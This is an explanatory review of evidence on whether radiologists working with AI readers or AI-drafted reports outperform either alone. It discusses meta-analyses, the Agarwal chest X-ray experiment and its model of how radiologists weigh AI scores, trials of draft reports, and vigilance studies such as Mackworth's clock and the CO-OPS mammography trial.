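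These comparisons count every error equally, which may be wrong for radiology. Another referee of the meta-analysis objected that hospitals insist on having a human involved because they are "worried about tail performance", meaning rare but serious failures, and that average accuracy misses this. In response, Vaccaro and colleagues suggested measures that weight errors by how serious they are. In the case where the radiologist corrects 30 AI errors but changes 35 correct readings to wrong ones, the combination is less accurate than the AI. If the 30 were missed cancers and the 35 were false alarms that a second X-ray would clear up, most people would still want the radiologist. But this has to be shown for the particular errors, since a radiologist can also overrule a correct AI reading of cancer.

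### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues tested their conditions on seven sets of readings by clinicians, none of them of chest X-rays. Each time, the clinician gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The table gives the accuracy of each. It also shows how often clinicians corrected an error or changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, calculated from the published pattern counts.

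| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | AI errors put right | Correct AI readings spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 203 | 249 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 72 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 414 | 702 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 339 | 360 |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 546 | 360 |
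| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 55 | 25 |
| Colorectal lesions on endoscopy | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1,199 | 424 |

The combination outperformed the clinicians alone in all seven comparisons, but it outperformed both the clinicians and the AI only in the last three. The clinicians were more accurate than the AI in those three and less accurate in the other four.

The knee MRI set is the failure closest to chest radiology, because its readers were radiologists. Out of 1,548 readings, the AI was right in 1,242 and the final decision in 1,196. The radiologists corrected 203 of the AI's errors but ended up wrong on 249 readings the AI had right, which accounts for the difference of 46. They kept their own answer in 202 of the 223 cases where only they were right, but switched to the AI's answer in only 46 of the 284 cases where only the AI was right. If they had switched in 93 of those cases,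 with everything else unchanged, they would have beaten the AI.

The endoscopists who judged colorectal lesions kept fewer of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, 954 of 1,494, but switched to the AI's answer in 827 of the 1,078 cases where only the AI was right. They were also more accurate than the AI to begin with, so they had more AI errors to correct. The final decision was right in 8,490 of 10,580 cases, compared with 8,131 for the endoscopists alone and 7,715 for the AI alone.

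By Campagner and colleagues' own counts, clinicians overruled the AI too often in all four failures. They kept between 85% and 91% of their own correct answers, but switched to the AI's answer in only 16% to 41% of the cases where only the AI was right. This is the opposite of the "dominance trap" that the paper uses to explain the failures, in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. Clinicians may have overruled the AI too often partly because of the study's design, since people who have already committed to an answer could be reluctant to change it.

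Two endoscopy tasks from the same large study show that the outcome may depend little on the clinicians' judgement. By the ratio in the general rule above, they chose their overrides slightly better on small-bowel lesions (1.29) than on colitis (1.17). Yet the combination failed on small-bowel lesions, where they needed a ratio of about 1.35, and succeeded on colitis, where they needed only 0.82 because they were the stronger member.

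These data have several limitations. Five of the seven sets, including all four failures, used a simulated AI, whose errors may differ from those of real software. The spinal set had only 12 images. Twelve radiologists reading 120 knee scans each would make 1,440 readings, but the counts show 1,548. Seven orthopaedists reading 12 spinal images each would make 84, but the counts show 288.

Deciding a second time may also help by itself. In the colorectal set, endoscopists changed their answer 418 times when the AI had agreed with it. The AI's advice can hardly explain these changes, which account for 72 of the 359 correct answers the endoscopists gained. Campagner and colleagues describe the seven sets as an illustration, not a controlled test, which seems fair.

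### What the average experiment finds

Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis is the usual starting point for claims about how often people and AI together do better than either alone. They found 106 experiments, in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These experiments gave 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores among participants. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

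The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of their two members (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). They also did better than the weaker member (g = 1.14), so the typical combination performed somewhere between its two members.

Whether the combination beat both members depended on which member was stronger. It did when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team used the same design for three tasks, two of which show this contrast. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%.

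Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the 1,000-film example shows that this explanation isn't necessary. With the same skill at choosing when to override the AI, people will beat a weak AI and fall short of a strong one, because the mix of disagreements changes. The meta-analysis cannot separate these explanations because it contains averages, not patterns of disagreement.

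It is also unclear how well the overall figure fits radiology. Checking a chest film for one finding with AI involves image data, a deep learning model and a yes-or-no answer. The average g was 0.07 for comparisons with image data and −0.02 for those with deep learning models, neither reliably different from zero, but it was −0.53 for tasks with a yes-or-no answer. The experiments varied widely, many used paid online workers instead of experts, and they covered only tasks that researchers chose to study. Picking the better member after seeing the scores also biases the comparison somewhat against the combination.

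The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. The pattern was much the same, with combinations doing better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better member alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons included a test of the AI alone, so fewer than one in ten could show complementarity. In radiology, these results apply more to software that drafts reports than to software that marks findings, which the review excluded because it is not generative.

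Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) make the strongest challenge to the pessimistic reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers in the original meta-analysis and found that the typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Under those conditions, people cannot learn when the AI is unreliable.

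Only ten of the studies gave feedback. Their average effect size (g) relative to the better member was 0.12, compared with −0.17 for conditions without feedback. Where the AI also explained its answers, the average was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. The uncertainty is wide, and no study compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about those ten studies could explain the result.

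If Berger and colleagues are right, radiologists may do better than the average participant in these experiments because they use the same software for months. But that experience only helps if they find out when they were wrong, and they may never find out for findings without a definitive test. On those findings, a radiologist could learn little more from a year with the software than a volunteer learns from 30 cases.

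A combination can do better than both members even when the AI is stronger than the person. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports an experiment in which people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than the model alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Some of this gain may come from working through a problem together rather than choosing between two finished answers, since choosing cannot help when both answers are wrong. A radiologist who gets a mark on a film has less opportunity to work through the problem with the AI.

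### Where useful disagreements come from

A radiologist can correct the AI only on films that the AI gets wrong and the radiologist gets right. The number of such films depends on how many errors each makes and how much those errors overlap. In the 1,000-film example with the original AI, both were wrong on 50 films. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 15, since 15% of 10% is 1.5%. The radiologist would then have been right on 85 of the AI's 100 errors instead of 50, and the best possible accuracy would have been 98.5% instead of 95%.

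In practice, people and AI tend to make errors on the same cases, because hard cases are hard for both. In the colorectal set, the endoscopist and the AI were both wrong 1,371 times, about twice as often as if their errors were independent. Radiologists and AI readers both have trouble with nodules hidden behind other structures, so their errors on chest films probably overlap somewhat too. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives exact conditions on how the errors must be related for a combination to beat both members, and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on several sets of real forecasting questions. Prompts designed to make the models err differently from people had little effect.

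Useful disagreements can be hard to find even where they exist. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave more than 420 people and the model GPT-5-mini questions on knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the items. Choosing between the two answers based on each side's confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, about a twentieth of the possible gain. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence did little to help decide when to use a person's answer.

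Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. The people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. On questions the AI got wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The participants were non-experts and far less accurate than the model, so trained radiologists may well be better at catching its errors. But the result shows that a combination can slightly outperform the AI even when people are not much good at correcting it.

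*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) puts both problems into one model. It takes the value the AI's reading would add if the radiologist made perfect use of both the reading and their own information, then subtracts the loss from imperfect use. If the loss is larger than the value, the AI makes the radiologist perform worse.

The imperfect use they study is what they call correlation neglect, or signal dependence neglect, which means treating the AI's reading as independent evidence when it rests partly on what the radiologist has already seen. For example, a radiologist notices a faint opacity and the AI marks the same spot because of the same shadow. A radiologist who counts this as two separate signs of disease will be too confident.

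In the model, the best arrangement depends on how much of the AI's information the radiologist already has:

- With little overlap, the combination is best at first, and the AI alone is best once it is good enough.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the radiologist worse, a better one gives complementarity, and a very good one is best alone.
- With a lot of overlap, the combination is never best, and the choice passes straight from the radiologist alone to the AI alone.

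In all three cases the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. This assumes that people keep making the same mistake, so it does not predict what will happen at any particular hospital. But it is a reason to care about what the radiologist knows that the AI doesn't. The radiologist's access to the patient's history and earlier films reduces the overlap. Giving the software the same records increases the overlap again, though the records may also make the software more accurate.

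### Complementarity as evidence of a reliable process

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, ask how complementarity helps a patient decide whether to believe a report produced by a radiologist and an AI. They build on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. They treat the whole arrangement as the process, including the radiologist, the software and the rules for using them together. A record of complementarity is evidence that this process is reliable, because it suggests that each member has been catching the other's errors.

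Ferrario and colleagues argue that outperforming both members is neither necessary nor sufficient for a combination to be reliable. If the AI were perfect, no combination could beat it, yet a radiologist who always deferred to it would be part of a perfectly reliable process. Two poor readers can also do better together than either does alone and still perform poorly. An average gain can hide a loss for some group of patients, and it does not show how much work the gain took. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want a gain that is large enough to matter, lasts through software updates and does not come from overloading the radiologist. They would weigh it alongside other evidence, such as tests under the conditions of actual use and monitoring for errors.

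This seems right about the patient, who has no reason to care whether a correct report came from one reader or two. But a hospital deciding whether to keep a radiologist on a task has reason to care about complementarity, because it directly compares the radiologist and AI together with either one alone. Complementarity is always measured on past films, though, and the result can go out of date quickly. In the 1,000-film example, the radiologist improved on the AI's results before a single software update and made them worse after it, while working the same way throughout.

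## What happens when radiologists see AI readings

The seven datasets that Campagner and colleagues used included no chest films. The most informative experiment on chest films is by Agarwal and colleagues, who first issued their paper in July 2023 and last revised it in August 2026. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, more than earlier experiments of this kind, and measured the accuracy of the radiologists alone, the AI alone, and the radiologists with the AI's output. Seeing the output changed the radiologists' readings but on average did not make them more accurate.

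### How the experiment worked

Agarwal and colleagues used chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system. Each radiologist read X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's output, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results.

The AI was CheXpert, an academic algorithm from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest films. It returned a probability for each finding on a list but did not mark the image. Before they started, the radiologists looked at fifty example films with the algorithm's scores, learned that it used only the image, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16% of them thought the AI was inaccurate.

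For each finding, the radiologist moved a slider to show how likely it was, then said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity (a pale patch where the lung should contain air) and any abnormality of the heart or mediastinum.

Radiologists differ a lot in skill, which favours comparing each one with themselves, but people who read the same film twice may remember it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used three designs:

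- In the largest, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' films, 15 in each condition. Nobody saw the same patient twice, so memory could not interfere, but the results don't show how one radiologist's reading of one film changes when the AI's score appears.
- To capture that change, 33 staff radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions. They do not seem to have remembered the AI's scores, because a score from an earlier session no longer pulled their readings towards it.
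- A further 35 radiologists read 50 patients' films without the AI and then again with it. The AI could not have influenced their unaided readings, but some of the change might come from looking at the film a second time.

Five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital, each with at least ten years' experience, set the right answers by reading all 324 films along with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50%. By this standard, the two main findings were present in about 15% of cases.

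### Readings that moved without improving

The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85 when measured against the five experts' answers, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's score with a radiologist's unaided reading reached 0.88. The radiologists' readings therefore contained some information that the AI's scores did not, and complementarity was possible on these films, at least when a formula combined the two.

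To see how the radiologists used the scores, Agarwal and colleagues measured how far each stated probability was from the experts' answer. A radiologist who gives a finding a 30% chance is off by 0.70 if the experts consider it present and by 0.30 if they consider it absent. When they saw only the film, the radiologists were off by 0.226 on average.

Seeing the AI's scores brought the radiologists' probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's, so they were clearly using them, but their distance from the experts' answer hardly changed. It grew by an estimated 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, which is consistent with an improvement of about 2% at most. The radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI. Clinical history, by contrast, brought them 4.0% closer to the experts' answer. Some of that gain may only be because the experts had read the history too, since the gain disappeared when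 Agarwal and colleagues took the reference answers from participants who had seen only the X-ray.

Average accuracy stayed flat because gains and losses roughly cancelled. Radiologists who saw the AI's score for a finding were more accurate than those who did not when the score was below 20%, but less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. Very few films had scores above 80%, so the effect there is unclear.

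Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by the radiologist's own unaided probability. The AI improved readings when the radiologist had been unsure, and worsened them when the radiologist had been confident that the finding was absent. This is weaker evidence than sorting by the AI's score, because they used the same unaided reading to sort the cases and as the baseline. A radiologist who gives a normal film a 2% chance of disease one month might give it 8% the next month even without the AI, and the difference would look like harm from the AI. Sorting by the AI's score avoids this problem because the score is the same whoever reads the film.

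Someone who used the scores perfectly could not do worse on average for having seen them, because they could disregard any score that added nothing. Since the radiologists did do worse when the scores were middling, they must have combined the AI's reading with their own in the wrong way or misunderstood what the scores meant.

### How radiologists weigh the AI against themselves

Agarwal and colleagues describe the mistake with a model from behavioural economics that works in odds instead of probabilities. A 20% chance of disease means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each score from the AI has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the AI gives that score to films with the finding than to films without it. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns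 the multiplication into addition, and each part can then have its own weight:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's score) + d × log(own odds)

Here b is the weight the radiologist gives the AI's output, and d is the weight they give their own reading. Under Bayes' rule both are 1. A radiologist shows automation neglect, giving the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, if b is smaller than d, and automation bias if b is larger.

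A radiologist can also use the wrong likelihood ratio. The radiologist and the AI read the same film, so the correct ratio takes account of what the radiologist has already seen. In this model, signal dependence neglect means using the ratio for films in general instead.

In an invented example, a radiologist estimates a 20% chance of pneumonia and recommends treatment at 30% or above. The AI's score has a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own, but 1.5 given what the radiologist has already seen. Giving the AI half weight means taking the square root of the ratio, because the weight multiplies the ratio's logarithm.

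| How the radiologist uses the score | Final odds | Final estimate | Recommends treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not see it | 0.25 | 20% | No |
| Correctly | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 27% | No |
| Correct ratio, half weight | 0.25 × 1.22 = 0.31 | 23% | No |
| Ratio of 4, full weight | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 50% | Yes |
| Ratio of 4, half weight | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 33% | Yes |

Automation neglect alone cannot make the decision worse. A radiologist who uses the correct ratio but gives it too little weight moves from 20% towards 27% and stops somewhere in between. If this takes them across the treatment threshold, the correct estimate of 27% must be across it too. They will sometimes fail to change a decision they should have changed, but they will never change a correct decision to a wrong one. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for any threshold, assuming that the radiologist gives their own reading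 its full weight.

There is no such protection against signal dependence neglect. The radiologist in the last row is sceptical of the AI and discounts it by half, but still counts the same shadow twice, once in their own reading and once in the AI's. They end up at 33% and recommend treatment, which neither their own reading nor the correct combination would support.

The two mistakes partly offset each other. In this example, a radiologist who gave the ratio of 4 a weight of about 0.29 would get the right answer. So teaching radiologists to trust the AI more without also teaching them about the overlap could do harm, by moving them from the last row of the table towards the one above it.

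Counting a score as independent evidence can move a radiologist in the wrong direction. If a radiologist sees an obvious opacity and the AI gives the film a score of 40%, the score taken alone seems to favour disease, because most films score lower. But films with an obvious opacity usually score much higher, so the 40% should make this radiologist less sure. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the two likelihood ratios pointed in opposite directions in 22.5% of readings, where the AI increased the average distance from the experts' answer by 0.042. In 25.1% of readings, a radiologist who took the score as independent evidence would move in the right direction without going too far, and the AI reduced the distance by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, they could overshoot, and the distance grew by 0.032. Weighted by how common they are, these effects add up to almost nothing, which is consistent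 with the flat average.

### How sure the diagnosis is

Agarwal and colleagues fitted three versions of the model to cases that the same radiologist had read with and without the AI. The version in which radiologists treat the AI's score as independent evidence fitted far better than the two in which they allow for the overlap, and only that version reproduced the harm at middling scores. By its estimate, radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. They relied mainly on their own judgment, even though Bainbridge doubted that people had grounds to overrule a better machine.

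The evidence for double counting seems stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. People's stated probabilities are often inaccurate. For example, a radiologist's "30%" might describe findings that are present only 10% of the time. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the unaided readings for this, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist. The double-counting version still fitted better than the other two, though less well than before. They had registered the experiment in advance, but not this part of the analysis.

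They leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood the scores. A misunderstanding seems quite possible, because in the design with 159 radiologists, the AI's scores averaged about 31%, roughly twice the share of cases in which the experts found something. A radiologist who read a score of 30% as a 30% chance of a finding would have worried too much, even without counting the same evidence twice. If this is the main problem, rescaling the scores might fix a good part of it, but it would do little for a radiologist who ignores the overlap.

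Whatever the cause, the losses were large enough that when Agarwal and colleagues analyzed who should read each case, they rarely chose a radiologist with AI.

### How far the result carries

CheXpert is an old algorithm by the standards of the field, and it returned only numbers, such as 35% for "airspace opacity", without showing where on the X-ray the problem might be. An AI reader that marks a spot gives the radiologist something to look at again. It might also reduce double counting, because the radiologist can see whether the mark is on a shadow they had already considered. A newer and more accurate algorithm would not necessarily lead to a better result, though, since a radiologist needs more discernment to improve on a better AI.

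None of the patients had earlier chest films, which radiologists can use but CheXpert cannot. If the radiologists had had such films, their readings would probably have overlapped less with the AI's, so the experiment may understate what a radiologist can add in a hospital that keeps good records.

The radiologists worked remotely on past cases, used sliders instead of writing a report, and knew that no patient was waiting for the answer. But carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results. The radiologists were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who originally read the films, and offering them a $120 bonus for accurate readings made no measurable difference.

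The radiologists' limited practice with the AI is a bigger concern. In the largest design, each radiologist used it on just 30 films, so Berger and colleagues' objection to short experiments applies here too. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether training or longer experience would help.

The correct answers in this experiment are also only expert opinion, and the AI's lead over the radiologists depends on which experts supplied them. When the answers came from other participants who had seen the clinical history, the AI beat only 43% of the radiologists. The finding that radiologists got no clear average benefit from seeing the AI's scores is more robust. Under six other ways of scoring the readings, the effect ranged from an improvement of 0.006 to a worsening of 0.019.

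### Which readers gain

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better on average with the AI. If a hospital could identify them in advance, it could give the AI only to them. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used data from the same experiment to test whether less experienced or less accurate radiologists gain most. According to Agarwal and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted a radiologist's gain. They also cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin, which found larger gains among radiologists with a better-calibrated idea of their own accuracy. That fits the arithmetic of disagreements, in which radiologists benefit from knowing when the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

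Other researchers have found that juniors gain most. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, had 18 people at a Taiwanese hospital look for pneumothorax on 125 films, first without AI and a month later with a commercial AI reader that marked suspicious areas. Unlike most such studies, this one also scored the AI alone, which had an AUC of 0.965. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows how much of the gap between the readers and the AI closed when the readers had its help. Radiographers are the staff who take the X-rays.

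| Readers (three in each group) | AUC without AI | AUC with AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.908 | 0.933 | 44% |
| Senior radiology residents | 0.850 | 0.889 | 34% |
| Junior radiology residents | 0.777 | 0.864 | 46% |
| Postgraduate-year doctors | 0.711 | 0.832 | 48% |
| Senior radiographers | 0.840 | 0.879 | 31% |
| Junior radiographers | 0.607 | 0.837 | 64% |

Every group improved, which is augmentation, but none reached the AI's own score, so there is no sign of complementarity. The junior radiographers gained nine times as much as the radiologists, largely because they started further behind. Most groups closed between a third and a half of the gap between their own score and the AI's. Anyone who closes that share of the gap with a very accurate AI will always improve, and people who start with lower scores will improve more.

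This does not really contradict Yu and colleagues, because their data came entirely from professional radiologists, while the largest gains in Taiwan were among people who do not normally report films. The AI in Taiwan was also much further ahead of its readers than CheXpert was, and it looked for a single finding that it detects very well.

The Taiwanese figures are rough. With 125 films and three readers in a group, the difference between the AI and the unaided radiologists was not statistically reliable, and the assisted radiologists may have been as accurate as the AI. The readers rated each film on a five-point scale while the AI gave percentages, and a coarse scale tends to lower an AUC a little. Everyone read the films without AI first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The readers also had no clinical information, one of the main things a radiologist could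 have added.

### Faster and more confident with commercial software

A 2026 study by Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich is a better guide to ordinary practice, because its patients were not hand-picked. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports that five radiologists read the X-rays of 1,200 consecutive patients once without AI and once with each of four commercial AI readers. They waited 14 days between sessions and saw the cases in random order. They looked for pneumothorax, pleural effusion, nodules, masses in the mediastinum, and infiltrates (hazy areas that often mean infection). The reference standard was the final clinical report, supplemented by CT when available.

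None of the four AI readers consistently improved accuracy. For effusions and nodules, some radiologists became less accurate with some of the AI readers because they reported more findings that were not there. The five radiologists had one to six years' experience, and AI is supposed to help less experienced radiologists most. Their results fit Yu and colleagues' conclusion that inexperience alone doesn't predict a benefit.

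Three of the five did get faster, saving a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four of the five felt more confident. Some also asked for a senior colleague's opinion less often when they used certain AI readers. Their confidence may have grown without a gain in accuracy because they counted the AI's agreement as independent support, but the study did not test for this and there are other explanations. Such confidence matters more in a hospital than in an experiment, because a radiologist who feels sure is less likely to ask someone else to look.

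EMJ gives no figures for the four AI readers alone. The study shows no consistent augmentation, but without those figures we can't tell whether the radiologists were improving on the AI readings or making them worse. Their failure to improve is unsurprising if an AI reader was worse than they were, but if it was better, they were failing to use a good second opinion.

### Radiologists who edit a draft

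When the AI drafts the report, the easiest course for the radiologist is to leave the text as it is. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* describes an example from an experiment with five radiologists. On one film, the AI's draft mentioned scattered calcified granulomas, which are usually harmless scars. Four of the five radiologists put the calcifications in their reports, and only one kept the nodule finding. One film proves little, and the AI may well have been right about it. But this result looks quite unlike the behavior of radiologists who give the AI a quarter of its proper weight. Radiologists may find a sentence harder to discount than a percentage.

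In a subset of 258 cases in that experiment, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 77.7% to 87.4% for abnormalities of the pleura and from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened mediastinum. These gains are substantial, but sensitivity does not measure false alarms, which may also have risen.

*From Bench to Bedside* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented trial of drafts in clinical practice. The researchers built a small model, Janus-Pro-CXR, on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested it on 297 patients at three Chinese hospitals. They randomly assigned three junior radiologists to edit the model's drafts and three to write their own reports. One radiologist from each group reported on every patient, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before the hospital issued one. Unlike Agarwal and colleagues' participants, these radiologists could see earlier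 images and the full medical history. The researchers also gave the model key parts of the history.

Five experienced radiologists rated the juniors' reports on a five-point scale. Reports written from drafts scored 4.37 on average, compared with 4.11 for those written without them, and took 119 seconds instead of 147. The saving was larger, 39 seconds, for patients with three or more findings.

Drafts seem to improve quality mostly by preventing bad reports. When the experts compared the two reports on each patient side by side, a majority preferred the one written from a draft in 52.7% of cases, so a typical report was probably about as good either way. But the ratings varied much less with drafts, with a standard deviation of 0.50 instead of 0.81, which suggests that weak reports became less common. Preventing weak reports may be more useful than improving typical ones, since weak reports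 are presumably the ones that lead to patients being harmed.

Each group had only three radiologists, so part of the difference could be that the group with drafts had better radiologists. Experts rated the quality of the reports, but the trial didn't measure whether the diagnoses were right. The radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 55.2% of patients, compared with 36.4% for those without. Bai and colleagues think the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn a "possible" diagnosis into a definite one. That could mean more correct diagnoses or more false alarms, and the published ratings don't show which.

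The trial also compared the AI alone with radiologists, but only by asking experts which reports they preferred. In 30% of cases, most of the experts preferred the model's unedited draft to the report a junior radiologist wrote without AI. The model apparently wrote worse reports than the radiologists, yet they still produced somewhat better reports with its help. This fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that combinations of people and AI tend to succeed when the person is stronger than the AI. But preferences are a poor substitute for a measure of accuracy, and the model's average rating of 3.22 cannot be compared directly with the juniors' scores because it comes from different films.

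Drafts saved time in other studies too. HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* describes a study of 23,960 X-rays in an academic health system, where reports took 160 seconds with drafts and 189 without, a saving of 15.5%. In another trial, covered in Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025), drafts saved about a quarter of the time, and the radiologists accepted more of the AI's reports as the trial went on. They may have learned when the drafts were reliable, or started checking them less.

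Some of the time that AI appears to save may have little to do with reading the film. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes a small experiment in which eight readers took 88 seconds per film to write a free-text report, 37 seconds to fill in a structured form, and 25 seconds when AI had already filled in the form. The form alone accounted for about 51 of the 63 seconds saved. The readers went through the same 35 films in a fixed order, so they may also have got faster because they recognised the films. Novices gained most here as well, and with the AI's help they were about as accurate as the more experienced readers.

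The largest comparison is Aidoc's own preliminary study of First Read, released in November 2026, which covered more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays that radiologists had read with or without the software. Imaging Technology News reports that independent specialists, who did not know which reports had started as drafts, agreed with 96.2% of the chest X-ray reports written with the software and 93.9% of those written without it. For CT, clinically significant discrepancies fell from 4.4% to 2.4%, a larger drop than for chest X-rays. Blinding the reviewers strengthened the study, but unless cases were randomly assigned to have a draft, the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as in their cases or radiologists.

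Aidoc reported no results for drafts that no radiologist had edited, so we can't tell whether the apparent augmentation is real. Chest X-ray reports written with drafts had significant discrepancies in 3.3% of cases. If the unedited drafts had them in 10% of cases, the radiologists were catching most of the software's errors, but if the rate was only 2%, the radiologists were making the reports worse.

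## Attention when the AI is almost always right

A radiologist who edits drafts can catch the software's errors only by continuing to look for them. Bainbridge doubted that people could keep this up with a machine that seldom fails. Four different things could stop them, and they are easy to confuse:

- In a vigilance decrement, people detect fewer rare signals the longer they have been on watch. A break restores their performance.
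- In the prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they have only just started.
- Complacency means checking less because the system has been reliable. It could build up over months, and a break would do nothing about it.
- Plain fatigue comes from long hours or lost sleep, and affects common findings as well as rare ones.

### How rare the AI's misses are

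Suppose an AI reader with a sensitivity of 95% processes 10,000 films, 5% of which have a finding. It marks 475 of the 500 findings and misses 25, or one film in 400. A radiologist who reads 100 films a day would come across a miss about once every four working days. If the sensitivity rose to 99%, there would be five misses, and the radiologist would wait about 20 working days for each. (In the British trial, one in 400 was the rate of significant misses among the films marked normal, so the match is a coincidence.)

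How rarely radiologists find what they are looking for depends on how they use the software. If they read every film from scratch, one film in 20 shows disease. If they search only the films that the software marked normal, and its specificity is 80%, one film in 305 shows disease that the software missed, because the software has already taken out most of the films with disease.

### Mackworth's clock

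Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from Norman Mackworth, who set out in the 1940s to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators. Shalev describes the experiment in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step a second, and reported when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 steps. Their detection rate dropped after the first half hour and stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored it completely.

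The drop in performance was smaller than Bainbridge's wording suggests. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter published by the US National Academies, puts it at about 10% after half an hour, with a slower decline after that. In one version of the experiment, participants received a telephone message after an hour urging them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what people can do, or with Bainbridge's view that motivation doesn't help.

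Later experiments found the same decline in many tasks. According to the National Academies chapter, people often became more cautious about reporting a signal rather than less alert, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. They missed more signals but also raised fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell signals from non-signals declined mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events.

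Mackworth's signal also lasted only a moment, so anyone who looked away missed it. A chest film stays on the screen, and radiologists mostly decide for themselves how long to look and when to take a break. The experiment is therefore a reason to test for a vigilance decrement in radiology, but we can't use it to estimate how large the decrement would be.

### A million mammograms

The best test comes from breast screening. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms independently, in batches of about 40. If both go through a batch in the same order and their attention fades, both will be least attentive when reading the same women's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tried reversing the order for one reader. Their trial, CO-OPS, randomised 37,688 batches at 46 screening centres and included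 1,194,147 women and 360 readers.

Reversing the order made no difference. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers saw the cases in different orders and in 0.87% when they saw them in the same order. This alone doesn't rule out a decrement, because the reversal could have failed for other reasons, such as the second reader being able to see the first reader's decision at most of the centres. So Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also looked at single readers, who were about as likely to detect a cancer on the 40th case as on the first. But a batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for a decrement to show.

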